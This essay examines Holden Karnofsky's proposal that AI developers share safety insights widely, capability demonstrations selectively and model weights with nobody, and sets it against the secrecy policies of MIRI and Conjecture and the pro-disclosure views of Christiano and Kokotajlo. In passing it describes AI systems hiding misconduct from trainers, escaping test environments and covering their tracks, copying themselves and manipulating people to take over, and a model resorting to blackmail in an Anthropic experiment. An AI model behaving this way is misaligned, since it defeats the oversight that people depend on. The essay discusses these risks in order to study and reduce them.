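# Selective information sharing in Holden Karnofsky's analysis of the AI deployment problem

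## The deployment problem and the measures Karnofsky proposed

Selective information sharing means deciding, for each kind of information about advanced AI, whether to share it with everyone, only trusted parties, or nobody outside the developer. Holden Karnofsky proposed it in 2022 as part of his answer to what a careful AI company should do when it is close to building extremely powerful AI and less careful rivals are not far behind.

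Karnofsky was then co-CEO of Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, and Dwarkesh Patel introduced him as such on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He had joined the AI company Anthropic by the time of 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. In *What AI companies can do today to help*, a 2023 post on his blog Cold Takes, he disclosed that his wife worked at Anthropic, had earlier worked at OpenAI, and owned equity in both. These ties matter because a plan under which careful companies guard their secrets and stay ahead will also suit any company that thinks of itself as careful.

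In *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (February 2022), Karnofsky wrote that he and Luke Muehlhauser sometimes used the term "AI deployment problem" for the question of how and when to build and deploy powerful AI when nobody can be sure how safe the systems are or how close others are to deploying their own. He guessed that fewer than 20 people worldwide had full-time jobs working on questions of this sort. *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (2022) describes the better-known alignment problem as the problem of building AI systems that perform as intended and avoiding a world run by misaligned ones. A company could do well on alignment and still face the deployment problem, because its rivals are not obliged to take the same care.

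### Magma's position

Karnofsky approached the deployment problem through a "nearcast", which he proposed in August 2022 in *AI strategy nearcasting*. A nearcast is a strategic analysis that assumes transformative AI arrives in a world much like today's. Transformative AI means, roughly, systems that can automate everything people do to advance science and technology. The term "nearcast" plays on nowcasting, in which forecasters ask who would win an election held today. Karnofsky made this assumption because, if powerful AI is decades away, an action that helps in one version of events does harm in another, and an adviser can recommend hardly anything. He also expected advance thinking to be worth most if the technology comes soon, because that would leave the least time to think. He granted that people may be bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and he expected any nearcast to look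 silly in places with hindsight.

The protagonist is an AI company called "Magma", which Karnofsky took from the researcher Ajeya Cotra along with many of her assumptions. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, also from August 2022, Magma has good reason to think it can develop transformative AI within a year. It also has between six months and two years to take special safety measures before there is much chance of anyone else deploying such a system. Magma trains its system through "human feedback on diverse tasks". To oversimplify, people give the system a thumbs up or a thumbs down on a very wide range of work until it becomes good at earning approval. A system trained this way may learn to look well behaved. If the trainers penalise the misconduct they can see, they may be teaching it to misbehave only where they can't see or can't stop it. Because of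 this risk, Magma can't simply test the system, fix the problems it finds and release it.

The window of six months to two years is how far others are behind Magma's first transformative system. The scenario could run much longer, because Magma spends much of it trying to stay ahead. The window is also a fairly generous assumption. If a rival were two weeks behind, Magma would gain almost nothing by delaying, and Karnofsky sets that case aside. He also concedes that a world that stays nearly unchanged until just before transformative AI must then change very abruptly, and says reality is likely to differ from the scenario in this respect.

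Magma can contribute to a catastrophe by acting or by holding back. "Action risk" is the risk that Magma's own system turns out to have aims nobody intended and overpowers humanity once it finds a way to. Karnofsky thinks free access to the internet might be enough, since the system could exploit security holes, copy itself and manipulate people into helping. "Inaction risk" is the risk that Magma declines to build a powerful system and somebody less careful deploys one instead. Magma's top-level goal is to reduce inaction risk without creating action risk, and what it tells other people greatly affects whether it can. Inaction risk falls if Magma gives competitors a working alignment method, but rises sharply if an incautious rival steals a powerful model, since the theft saves the rival most of the work of building one.

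All of this depends on Magma being more careful than the companies trailing it. Every company in a race has a motive to believe this about itself. Karnofsky acknowledges the bias but offers no test to remove it.

The second actor in the deployment analysis is IAIA, a hypothetical International AI Agency whose name echoes the International Atomic Energy Agency. It could be anything from a private nonprofit to a treaty-backed body. IAIA tracks projects that might produce transformative AI, presses them to take safety measures, and acts to censure or shut down the dangerous ones. As a nonprofit, it could monitor only the companies that agreed to it. Karnofsky mostly pictures its power as informal, because it has attracted enough expertise that governments follow its recommendations by default. It also gathers lessons from many companies and passes them on, a job companies would probably find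 hard to entrust to a competitor.

Karnofsky assumes that Magma and IAIA are both good actors, "in actuality, not just in intention", and that each sees the other that way. He calls this a "relatively rosy setup" and defends it as the best way to show what strategies might be possible. That is reasonable, but information sharing depends on this assumption more than most of the plan does. Magma can tell IAIA how close it is to transformative AI only if it trusts IAIA not to leak the news or favour a rival. Karnofsky says that without that trust, Magma may have to stick to the steps it can take alone, and IAIA may come to treat Magma as an adversary.

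The scenario has three phases, without sharp boundaries between them. In Phase 1, nobody yet has an AI system that is both transformative and reliably aligned. Magma works on alignment and security, seeks deals with other companies, and produces what Karnofsky calls "public goods", such as evidence about whether misaligned AI is a real danger. Phase 2 begins when Magma has a system that is both powerful and safe, but less careful actors might still deploy one that isn't. Magma and IAIA can then use the safe system to counter that threat, for instance by having it find and patch security holes. If even this seems likely to fail, IAIA might recommend that governments suppress dangerous AI worldwide by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and a credible threat of military intervention. Karnofsky reserves the term last resort for knowingly taking a real risk of deploying catastrophically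 misaligned AI rather than standing by while others deploy theirs. Phase 3 begins once misaligned AI is no longer a serious threat anywhere, and the main worry becomes people and governments misusing AI that does what they tell it.

Karnofsky avoids saying that somebody "solves" alignment between Phase 1 and Phase 2. He expects a series of alignment problems that differ with the capability of the system. This would mean that Magma cannot publish a single, final solution, because a method that works on this year's system may fail on the next.

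### One measure among six

Karnofsky uses the phrase "selective information sharing" in the deployment analysis, which he posted on 21 September 2022 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites. He calls it a "crucial theme for Magma and IAIA" and returns to it in his closing list of implications for AI companies in the present. The popular version, *Racing through a minefield*, followed on Cold Takes on 22 December 2022. It compares the deployment problem to a race across a minefield where a single mine could endanger all the runners. Karnofsky divides the runners into cautious actors, meaning companies or governments that take the risk of misaligned AI very seriously, and incautious ones, which do not. He hopes that at any given moment the cautious actors together have the power to contain the others. Selective information sharing, which he explains as "so the incautious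 don't catch up", is one of six measures towards that end. Karnofsky's post of 20 February 2023 does not use the phrase, though it keeps much of the idea under other headings.

The other five measures look at first like separate lines of work. Each of them depends on who knows what.

Alignment, as a measure, means putting more technical effort into safety than the market would pay for. Karnofsky's candidate methods include building systems without far-reaching aims of their own, having systems check one another's work, and "digital neuroscience", which means examining a system's internal state instead of trusting its behaviour. If Magma keeps a method to itself, the method reduces only the risk from Magma's own systems. Karnofsky would find the situation nerve-wracking even if safety added just 10% to the effort of a project, because so many players might skip the extra work. Good methods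 therefore have to reach other developers, and Karnofsky proposes that Magma keep making them cheaper and easier to use.

Threat assessment means finding out how dangerous AI systems are and showing others the evidence. Ordinary monitoring may miss a system that hides its aims, so the work could involve building AI systems to audit other AI systems, or deliberately training a model to display some dangerous pattern without making it too dangerous. Most of the value depends on who sees the results. Evidence of high danger might persuade rivals to slow down, and evidence of low danger would let cautious companies move ahead with less agonising. But a convincing demonstration of an AI system outwitting its supervisors also advertises how capable AI has become.

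Two companies may race even though both would prefer to go slowly, because each fears the other. A deal between them could range from an agreement to exchange safety information to a full merger, though it would need careful design to comply with antitrust law. With a deal in place, they could talk more freely and spend more of their effort on precautions. Karnofsky's impression in 2022 was that companies held radically different views about which of them would matter in the long run, and he thought deals might come more easily once Magma had established itself as the likely leader. Magma would presumably do this by showing competitors some of what its systems can do, but that information can also make them race faster.

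In global monitoring, information flows the other way, from the projects to whoever is monitoring them. Karnofsky sketches a gradual route in which researchers develop tests for dangerous AI, leading companies promise not to build or deploy systems the tests show to be dangerous, newer companies feel pressure to promise the same, and governments eventually write the practice into regulations and treaties. For projects that don't volunteer information, he points to how the United States already monitors other countries, without their permission, for signs of nuclear weapons development. A monitor that knew the state of every leading project would be a tempting target for spies, so it would need security about as good as that of the most secure company it monitored.

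Defensive deployment means withholding AI systems until they are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, then deploying them urgently. Safe systems in wide use would leave fewer security holes for a misaligned system to exploit and would compete with it for money and allies. Karnofsky adds that the safe systems, along with the people and resources behind them, must be at least as powerful in total as the less safe ones that others might deploy. This condition makes defensive deployment the measure most exposed to theft. A system's weights, the numbers that training produces, are nearly all one needs to run a copy, so a thief can skip the expensive training and erase a year's lead overnight. Karnofsky thought that keeping out a state's hackers could require security well beyond what a commercial firm would normally aim for. *Planning for extreme AI risks*, a later playbook for a developer also called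 Magma, argues for starting on security early because it is arguably the way of limiting the spread of AI that takes longest to prepare.

### Information hazards

The idea that true information can do damage predates 2022. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in *Information Hazards* (2011), which defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the actual or potential spread of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". His definition excludes false information, though that can also hurt people.

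Several of Bostrom's categories fit Magma's situation closely. A "data hazard" comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen; an AI system's weights would belong here. An "idea hazard" can arise without any details, because knowing that something is possible can be enough to prompt a capable imitator to pursue it. Bostrom's example is the nuclear bomb. An "attention hazard" arises when someone points out which facts matter most, even if they are already published. He also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress a subject often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the secret is valuable. A company that used to publish freely and then falls silent could give itself away like this.

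Bostrom catalogued the harms information can do, but said he was not trying to determine how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. His definition therefore can't be used to decide when a harm is worth accepting. The vocabulary still spread among people who worry about AI. The Alignment Forum's *Information Hazards* wiki entry dates from June 2012, and Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* notes that many effective altruists and rationalists, the communities for whom Karnofsky was largely writing, seem to know and use the concept. AI developers had also been arguing for some years about what to publish. Karnofsky added to this debate the case of a company that is ahead of its rivals but has limited time. For such a company, the harm a piece of information can do depends heavily on who receives it.

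A passage in Bostrom closely resembles Magma's predicament and raises a possible difficulty for Karnofsky's plan. Bostrom considers a country with a large lead in military technology. Its secrets may leak faster as the gap widens, or it may be unable to keep more than about one generation of weapons to itself. In either case, a burst of research might only hurry both sides towards more destructive weapons without lengthening the lead. A leader that wants to stay ahead for as long as possible might therefore do best to advance at the slowest pace that preserves an acceptable lead. Karnofsky wants Magma to keep improving its systems' capabilities in Phase 2 so that safe AI stays ahead of unsafe AI. Whether this would lengthen Magma's lead or mostly speed up its followers depends on how much of what Magma learns reaches them.

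## What Karnofsky would share, with whom, and what he would keep secret

The hardest part of Karnofsky's proposal is the information he would share with some people but not others, which the summary "share safety, hide capabilities" leaves out.

In the minefield post, Karnofsky sorts information into three classes. He would share technical insights into reducing misalignment with everyone, and demonstrations of how powerful and dangerous AI systems might be with selected people. He would have the developer keep secret the specific code that would let a hacker deploy a dangerous system. He clarifies in a footnote that the program that trains a model may be fairly simple and worth little by itself, while the weights are very valuable. But in the deployment analysis he also wants Magma to guard information about its training processes. This would make safety insights harder to share, because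 much of what anyone knows about making AI safe is information about training.

Karnofsky would share safety insights even with reckless rivals. His example is knowledge of where security holes and misalignment tend to come from, which might lead an incautious developer to change its training and patch the holes. The developer wouldn't have to become more responsible, as long as it thought the fix was worth the trouble.

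He would spread awareness of the danger just as widely. A company unaware of the danger could train away all the misconduct it can see and sincerely believe its product is safe.

An impressive result can make incautious companies race harder and show them which abilities to aim for, so news about what the best systems can do may shorten Magma's lead. Safety fixes make the end of that lead less dangerous when rivals adopt them. The best argument for sorting information is that Magma can help make rivals' systems safer, which it couldn't do by publishing nothing, without losing as much of its lead as it would by publishing everything. This holds even if Magma sorts imperfectly.

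Karnofsky expects that in many cases knowledge of how to avoid misaligned AI will also be knowledge of how to build powerful AI, so some information can't be sorted by topic. He would like Magma and IAIA to share this dual-use information, case by case, with labs that are likely to make major efforts against misalignment, without necessarily making it public. He adds in a footnote that a recipient can also be dangerous if it is likely to use a well-aligned system for harmful ends, so even a government that takes misalignment very seriously could be the wrong one to tell.

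Karnofsky explicitly leaves open how Magma should define "cautious" and decide who qualifies. This is a large gap because everything in the middle class depends on the answer. Public promises and a well-staffed safety team are easy to see but also fairly easy to put on for show. Better evidence would come from inside a rival's projects, which the rival has its own reasons to keep secret. More than three years later, Karnofsky, by then an Anthropic employee, wrote that it was hard for the company to know the state of its competitors' safeguards and, to a significant extent, even what their models could do.

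### Warnings that double as advertisements

Two of Karnofsky's recommendations are in tension. In the deployment analysis, he says Magma should produce public goods for everyone, including demonstrations of AI systems exploiting security holes or manipulating their supervisors. In the minefield post, three months later, he recommends selectively sharing demonstrations of how powerful and dangerous AI systems might be. A recording of an AI system talking its supervisor out of a safety check would fit both categories. Karnofsky noticed the overlap and expected "a lot of hard judgment calls".

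His later argument against hype suggests why he would hesitate to release the recording. People could easily conclude from it that AI is powerful and frightening and that people like them should be the ones to build it, and miss the subtler lesson that the system may have learned to hide its aims. He had the same worry about governments. He thought anyone asking them to suppress dangerous AI should know them well enough to avoid persuading them instead to deploy the most advanced systems before their rivals do.

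Yet a warning with nothing striking in it may persuade nobody. In one Anthropic experiment, an AI model resorted to blackmail. A member of the company's alignment-science team told the writer Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the purpose was to have results "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about misalignment (quoted in Willison, 2026). A dry report of failure rates would have excited fewer competitors, but it would also have given policymakers less to remember.

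The conflict is mild when the public can already use the model. Rivals know roughly how capable it is, so the blackmail mainly shows them how it behaves under pressure. The conflict is much worse for Magma, because its most persuasive evidence comes from a system that outsiders may not know exists.

One way to ease the problem is to show the danger in a weaker system. Karnofsky thought it could be valuable to demonstrate unintended behaviour early, for instance by training a model on code that looks innocent but secretly does something else. A small model that plants hidden flaws provides evidence of a risk without requiring much of a technical achievement. Sceptics can dismiss it as a toy, though, and the obvious way to answer them is to repeat the experiment on a more powerful model.

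### Four things Magma might hold

This invented case shows how the sorting might go. Magma is a year ahead of its nearest rival and has four things that others would like to know about or own.

| What Magma holds | The public and incautious labs | IAIA and labs Magma considers cautious | What Karnofsky leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fix that stops training from rewarding the system for hiding mistakes | Yes | Yes | How much of its training set-up Magma should reveal along with the fix |
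| A recording of the system escaping its test environment and covering its tracks | A written warning, perhaps | Yes | Whether to show it to governments that might respond by racing |
| A training method that makes the system more honest and also better at long tasks | Probably not | Case by case | How much safety is worth how much of the lead |
| The weights | No | No | How much access to give outside testers |

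Magma can publish the fix if it works for any system that learns from human approval. But if it works only with an unusual training method that Magma invented, other labs would need a description of that method to use the fix, and Magma should keep that description secret.

Magma could withhold the recording and publish a written account of what happened, with IAIA vouching for it. The public might not believe an account without the evidence, particularly from a company that benefits if its competitors slow down.

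Karnofsky's guidance doesn't settle whether Magma should share its training method. Suppose a rival would catch up in twelve months with a system that has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. With Magma's method, it would catch up in six months, and the chance would fall to 10%. Sharing the method would halve the danger from this rival but shorten Magma's lead by six months. In that time, Magma might have found a technique that brought the danger down to 2%, or it might have found nothing. Karnofsky tells Magma to weigh such cases one by one, but he doesn't say how large a reduction in risk would justify losing a given number of months, and I doubt anyone could say in advance.

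Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the thumbs-up training that Magma uses, is a real method of this kind. It began partly as safety work and has since spread through the industry. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that some people take this success as a sign that such methods were commercial inventions that made AI more useful and had little to do with safety. If specialists still disagree about how to classify a famous method, Magma can't expect to classify a new one with much confidence.

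Model weights are the clearest case for secrecy, though not a perfectly clear one. Karnofsky wants companies to find ways of working with outside researchers, who can test a system through a controlled connection without holding a copy. A merger would also make former competitors insiders.

### What he asked companies to build

Karnofsky did not expect companies to develop the means for any of this by default, so he asked them to start in 2022, long before they had a system like Magma's. He wanted:

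- extremely strong information security, probably with a good deal of red-teaming, in which a company has people attack its own defences;
- legal frameworks for sharing information with trusted parties, including competitors (antitrust law permitting), without telling the public;
- internal limits on spreading news of new capabilities, especially exciting ones that could create hype and draw incautious newcomers into the field;
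- a process for deciding whether to publish each piece of research.

The review process would replace two simpler habits, which Karnofsky caricatured as "Publish everything, we're like a research university" and "Publish nothing, we don't want competitors seeing it". He expected early reviews to be clumsy and often wrong, which is a good reason to begin while the research is still fairly harmless.

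He also wanted companies to work out in advance which other parties were likely to be cautious and trustworthy, and whom they would approach if transformative AI seemed close. This advice doesn't define caution, but a company that has dealt with a competitor for years can judge it on more evidence than one that must decide in a week.

AI might eventually reduce how much projects need to trust each other. Karnofsky imagined deals in which each project lets the other's AI systems inspect it for signs of danger, using systems designed to report only what is relevant. A company could then prove that it was being careful without revealing how its models work. But both sides would first have to trust the inspecting systems, which is a version of the alignment problem they were trying to solve.

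### The argument against hype

In his February 2023 advice to AI companies, Karnofsky no longer used the phrase "selective information sharing" but kept most elements of the idea. He still wanted strong security, which he warned could take years to build, and processes for deciding what to publish and which safety researchers should have access to models. He suggested choosing employees and investors carefully, partly to reduce the risk of leaks. He thought releasing models openly would mostly worsen the risks that concerned him most, or at best leave them unchanged.

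Karnofsky was blunter than before about publicity: "The fewer flashy demos and breakthrough papers a lab is putting out, the better." He reasoned that alignment research, safety standards and security were at an early stage, and that public understanding of the risks would probably grow with time. Too much money arriving too quickly would fund many incautious companies.

Karnofsky answered the objection that it was too late to avoid hype by arguing that public attention moves on quickly and that investment in AI still had plenty of room to grow. He also considered two arguments for getting to powerful AI sooner. A delay might let a worse government take the lead, or it might give the world far more computing power by the time the technology arrives, so that everything then happens faster. He weighed these against his estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within ten years,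 which would leave very little time for work that had barely begun. He granted that a careful company needs some publicity to recruit staff and raise money, and called his view a best guess.

Whether delay helps depends on what people do with it. In 2025, Karnofsky doubted that anyone would have done much with the extra time if safety-minded people had slowed AI down a decade or two earlier. He thought a slowdown would be worth more now. But one more impressive demonstration matters less when impressive AI is already on sale. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano would go further and argue that publishing information about capabilities reduces risk overall.

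### Secrecy buys months

*Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) contains his fuller case for protecting weights. A thief who has the weights can also retrain the model, which would undo any work Magma did to make it safe.

Wiblin objected that even the greatest computer security effort in history might only raise the price of stealing a model to a billion dollars, which a state could easily pay. Karnofsky answered that people often botch difficult things. A state might fail several times, and by the time it succeeded the developer could have a better system. He added that a state able to steal a model might not be able to do so without getting caught, and governments could punish a theft they detected. On this view security doesn't have to be perfect, because even a few months' delay could matter a great deal.

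Karnofsky's advice to keep model weights from everyone suits Magma, his hypothetical AI company, because it has a long lead. It does much less for a company whose rivals have similarly capable models, and by July 2025 he was picturing ten such companies. He told 80,000 Hours that if three of them had superb protection against theft, the world would be hardly any safer, because a state could steal from one of the other seven. He had begun to put more emphasis on what security specialists call integrity, which here means preventing anyone from sabotaging a model or giving it a secret loyalty. Three sound models would still be very valuable even if attackers had corrupted the other seven.

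His picture of the race had changed the priorities in other ways. He thought too many AI companies don't believe in the risks or don't care, and would welcome a careful company's withdrawal as a better chance of winning. He therefore denied that AI companies are mostly stuck in a situation where everyone would like to slow down and nobody dares to go first. Companies that don't take the risks seriously won't adopt an expensive safety measure out of conscience, so he wanted frontier companies to do the costly work of developing safety measures until they were cheap enough for anyone to use, much as years of subsidised research made solar power competitive. He also wanted them to inform the world about how their models behave, in tests and in ordinary use, whatever their competitors chose to disclose. This gives more weight to openness than his 2022 classes did. It also weakens one reason for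 hiding impressive results, since rivals who are already moving as fast as they can would hardly speed up in response, though they could still learn what to aim for.

By then Karnofsky was working on these questions at Anthropic, where his wife is president and a co-founder. Wiblin put the family's stake at tens of millions of dollars, conceivably hundreds of millions. Karnofsky called the concern about bias completely legitimate and said that people should examine his arguments without trusting him. That advice is sound because his newer view is convenient for his employer: under it, a company needs less expensive protection for its weights. Readers can at least check the example of the ten companies for themselves.

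Karnofsky led the work on the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, which sets out how the company plans to handle the risks of increasingly capable models. He took responsibility for having emphasised the security of model weights in the past, and wrote that he still considered it extremely important but now had a better sense of how difficult it is against the strongest attackers. Anthropic's concentration on a few measures, such as limiting how much data can leave its systems, may have led it to neglect duller improvements to its security as a whole. He saw no plausible way for Anthropic to keep out state-backed thieves within about two years without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting its work so heavily that the effect would be similar. He didn't think Anthropic should do either unilaterally. A company that keeps pace with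 its rivals may therefore be unable to protect its weights from the attackers Karnofsky worried about most in 2022.

The practice of sharing different information with different people has fared better. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models, including models that only its own staff use, and it plans to let outside reviewers see more than the public does. If the company ever had strong assurance that a system would not cause a catastrophe through misalignment, but couldn't publish the evidence, Karnofsky expected it to offer that evidence privately to the relevant parties. He called outside review high-stakes and experimental, because a reviewer who treats the company unfairly can speak with authority about private details that the company can't easily discuss in reply. Impartial reviewers are also hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have friends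 in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing.

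## The case for more secrecy and the case for more openness

Some people who share Karnofsky's fear of misaligned AI would publish much less than he proposed, and others would publish much more. The more secretive group includes two organisations that kept much of their own alignment research private, although safety insights are the information Karnofsky most wanted to share.

### Secrecy by default

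The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment since the early 2000s, decided to make most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default", as its executive director, Nate Soares, explained in MIRI's *2018 update*. A result would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release it, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. By contrast, Karnofsky's publication review would have staff weigh each piece of research on its merits.

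MIRI's staff were trying to clear up basic confusions about what it means for a system to optimise something, or for people to aim such a system at a task, rather than building large models. They wanted new foundations for optimisation that people could understand better than today's machine learning. Soares used two comparisons to explain why even this work might be dangerous. Interval arithmetic gives an upper and a lower bound for every calculation, so users know how large the error could be. It won't make any computer faster, and Soares thought that if alignment research produces ideas like it, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to how researchers discovered the methods that can. An alignment insight like that might lead to more powerful AI five or ten years later, and Soares thought it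 very difficult to tell in advance which kind of insight MIRI had.

He conceded that the danger is smaller if powerful AI is close, because a new theory would have little time to influence how companies build it. This concession matters more now than it did in 2018. But MIRI's staff disagreed about timing, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if AI came soon.

Secrecy was also useful within MIRI. Researchers had been avoiding ideas when they worried about where those ideas might lead, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. The new policy let them have an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to publish. Soares also doubted that outsiders were missing much. He compared MIRI's current work to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell had turned them into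 a few equations.

MIRI expected substantial drawbacks from keeping its research private by default. Recruiting and assessing researchers would be harder, donors would have less to judge it by, and visitors and outside researchers would give it less useful criticism. In a comment on Rob Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), Ben Pace called the policy very bad for outreach and for building up the field, but sensible for a group that wanted research progress above all.

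Conjecture, an alignment company founded in March 2022, wrote far more detailed rules. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, made public that July, covers information that could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work people can. Staff label each project secret, private or public. A secret project has a written list of the individuals who may know about it, while staff may discuss a private one with listed groups, such as another alignment lab. Anyone can ask to start a secret project, and the coordinator, chief executive Connor Leahy, must agree unless he can show good reason to refuse. The members of a private project can publish it only if all of them and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree.

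The rules cover much more than Conjecture's own inventions. Employees may not reveal that the company has used a published technique for training networks faster, or even that it is interested in one, because this would draw attention to the technique, a risk Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

Conjecture also restricted what its own staff could know, and explained why with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all 30 do so is 74%. At 95% each it falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%. The same risk is a drawback of Karnofsky's selective sharing, since every cautious lab Magma confides in adds people who might talk.

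Readers of the policy found practical problems. A commenter from Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, warned that consulting outsiders could stretch a decision from days to months, and that a chief executive who was the only person to know every secret would have nobody to discuss strategy with. Another noticed that secrets become harder to release as more people learn them, because everyone who knows a secret must agree to relax its secrecy. Conjecture acknowledged that employees could find the work isolating, and that isolated people are more likely to reveal secrets.

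The company published the policy partly to make collaboration easier, since two organisations with the same rules can speak more freely when each knows what the other will keep quiet. This mostly didn't work. *Conjecture*, a November 2022 retrospective by Leahy, Black and colleagues, reported that no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar policy and that the company knew of only one that had privately adopted one. The company kept its rules for hazardous information but resolved to publish everything else faster and with less polish, because it wanted more outside criticism.

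The best argument against secrecy by default is that research needs criticism, and MIRI's history gives this some support. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, Soares wrote that the undisclosed research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. Secrecy denied outsiders the chance to spot any flaws in the theory and made it harder for others to learn from the attempt. Nothing shows that it caused the failure, though, and plenty of ambitious public research also fails.

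Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, circulated notes on an essay that takes the criticism further. According to the essay, a closed project tends to settle disputes through office politics and to tolerate waste. Secrecy brings immediate benefits, but these harms build slowly, so organisations stay secretive for too long. Corey Wood, who compiled the notes, objected that private companies keep their product development secret and don't seem to fail in this way. His colleague Florian Dorner suggested that the pursuit of profit prevents these problems. If Dorner is right, an alignment project needs outside critics more than a business does, because it can't use sales figures to find out that its theory is wrong.

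Soares later applied the idea more narrowly. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he supported research into the inner workings of AI systems but asked researchers to keep it closed insofar as it could significantly advance AI capabilities. They would share it freely within a network of people from several organisations who had committed not to use it to advance capabilities. Karnofsky wanted much the same for dual-use information. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan favoured more openness in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, arguing that researchers who expect to publish explain their work better and check it more carefully, and that publication brings new people into the field. They would still make an exception for work that advances capabilities more than alignment. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether the burden of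 proof falls on those who want to publish or those who want to withhold when nobody can tell how a piece of research would affect capabilities and alignment.

MIRI has since changed its priorities. Its 2024 strategy update puts policy and public communication ahead of research, and announces that the research team will expand, partly to communicate results better. The update doesn't say whether nondisclosure is still the default for MIRI's continuing research.

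### Publishing what AI systems can do

MIRI and Conjecture mainly guarded ideas that might help somebody build AI. Paul Christiano wrote about capability information, meaning what existing systems can and can't do. He had helped start ARC Evals (now METR), a team that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and he wrote *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) at the team's request, though he spoke only for himself. He thought evaluators should publish their test tasks, their results and frank accounts of a model's strengths and weaknesses, even if this drew more investment into AI. They could also publish small improvements to a system's design if these were hard to separate from the results. His argument doesn't cover model weights or training recipes.

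Christiano begins by arguing that developers who underestimate their own systems will take too few precautions. For example, how much a company should spend on security depends on what its model can do, because that affects how much harm a thief could do with it. Even a cautious developer might wrongly assume that its system can't distinguish a test from real use, and then rely on a test result that means very little.

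Governments also respond largely to what AI can do. Christiano expected information about capabilities to affect policy more than it affected investment or researchers' interests, unless a dramatic accident decided policy first. He thought this mattered most over the next few years, when most of the risk came from the chance that people would be taken by surprise.

People who build language models use them constantly and already have a good feel for their abilities, so a published evaluation mostly informs everybody else. Christiano also thought that those most eager to build powerful AI were already running into shortages of computing power, money and trained scientists, so more enthusiasm would speed them up only a little.

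He guessed that a realistic improvement in public understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent. He also guessed that the benefits of sharing capability information were 5 to 10 times the costs of the resulting acceleration, though he called that ratio a "wild guess". At that ratio, the benefits could be a quarter of what he guessed and still exceed the costs. But he had measured neither, and guesses of this kind can easily be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

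Christiano made a separate estimate for language-model agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in steps with tools such as a web browser. Evaluations of agents might help other people build better ones. He argued that if companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models and only millions on agents, easy improvements to agents would be left unmade until a later surge of investment produced them all at once. Making some of those improvements now would leave fewer to be made during the surge. He guessed that speeding AI up by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, and he was sympathetic to estimates from zero to 0.9 days.

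He also guessed that a day of technical safety work is worth about twice as much once AI systems are very powerful, because researchers can then study systems close to the ones that worry them. On these figures, the world breaks even if it loses a day now and gets back half a day later. It would lose the whole day if it got nothing back, and would get the equivalent of 1.8 days if it got back 0.9 of a day. Christiano thought the later time might be worth even more than double, particularly for making policy, so he leaned towards thinking that better agents would do no net harm. He still discouraged anyone from speeding them up on purpose.

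Christiano's estimate for agents has held up poorly. He reasoned that speeding up an area regains more time later when few people are investing in it, and AI companies have since put enormous sums into agents. He also considered agents comparatively safe because developers would build them from steps a person could follow. Critics expected developers to train agents directly on long, complicated tasks, and much of the progress since has come from such training. His ratio of 5 to 10 doesn't depend on agents, though, because that was his guess for capability information in general.

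Karnofsky's argument against hype, made five months earlier, is the most direct challenge to the ratio. Christiano accepted that capability information attracts investment, but thought that early investment makes later growth harder. If AI companies buy every available chip this year, they must wait for manufacturers to make more before they can grow much further. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that existing companies will speed up, but a weaker one to the fear that new companies will enter the field. If a demonstration draws in a reckless company, there is one more competitor that may ignore safety, and counting days gained and lost leaves out that harm.

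Christiano and Karnofsky could agree on a good deal in practice, since Christiano was asking for sober test results and Karnofsky was objecting mainly to flashy demonstrations. ARC Evals was more cautious than Christiano at the time. When it described its tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude that summer, it withheld the transcripts and the details of the agents. Christiano thought it should eventually share considerably more.

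### Requiring the leading companies to disclose

The most valuable information about AI capabilities concerns systems that outside evaluators may never see. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants companies to commit to revealing this information and governments to require disclosure. He made the case in April 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He uses "AGI" to mean a system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task.

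Kokotajlo guessed that a leading company typically had a new capability for three to nine months before it told the public. He predicted that companies would keep AGI secret for longer, while using it to automate their research and build even more powerful systems. They would fear that the public would be angry and that competitors would race harder to catch up. He expected them to confide in the White House, partly because a president who already supported the project would see a whistleblower as a traitor.

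In such a project, a few dozen people would have to find out whether the most powerful AI in the world was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously. Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was a misaligned superhuman system that this group believed was aligned. If the system turned out to be aligned, the same few people would hold unprecedented power, and even well-meaning ones might cling to it, for instance because they feared prosecution for risks they had taken earlier.

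Kokotajlo's worry about power points to a drawback that Karnofsky's 2022 plan barely considers. If Magma shares information only with IAIA and a few trusted labs, it leaves the decisions to a small group that outsiders can't check. Kokotajlo had once hoped to stop bad people from seizing power by making sure that good people reached AGI first, but he came to believe that the situation would be chaotic enough to tempt good people too.

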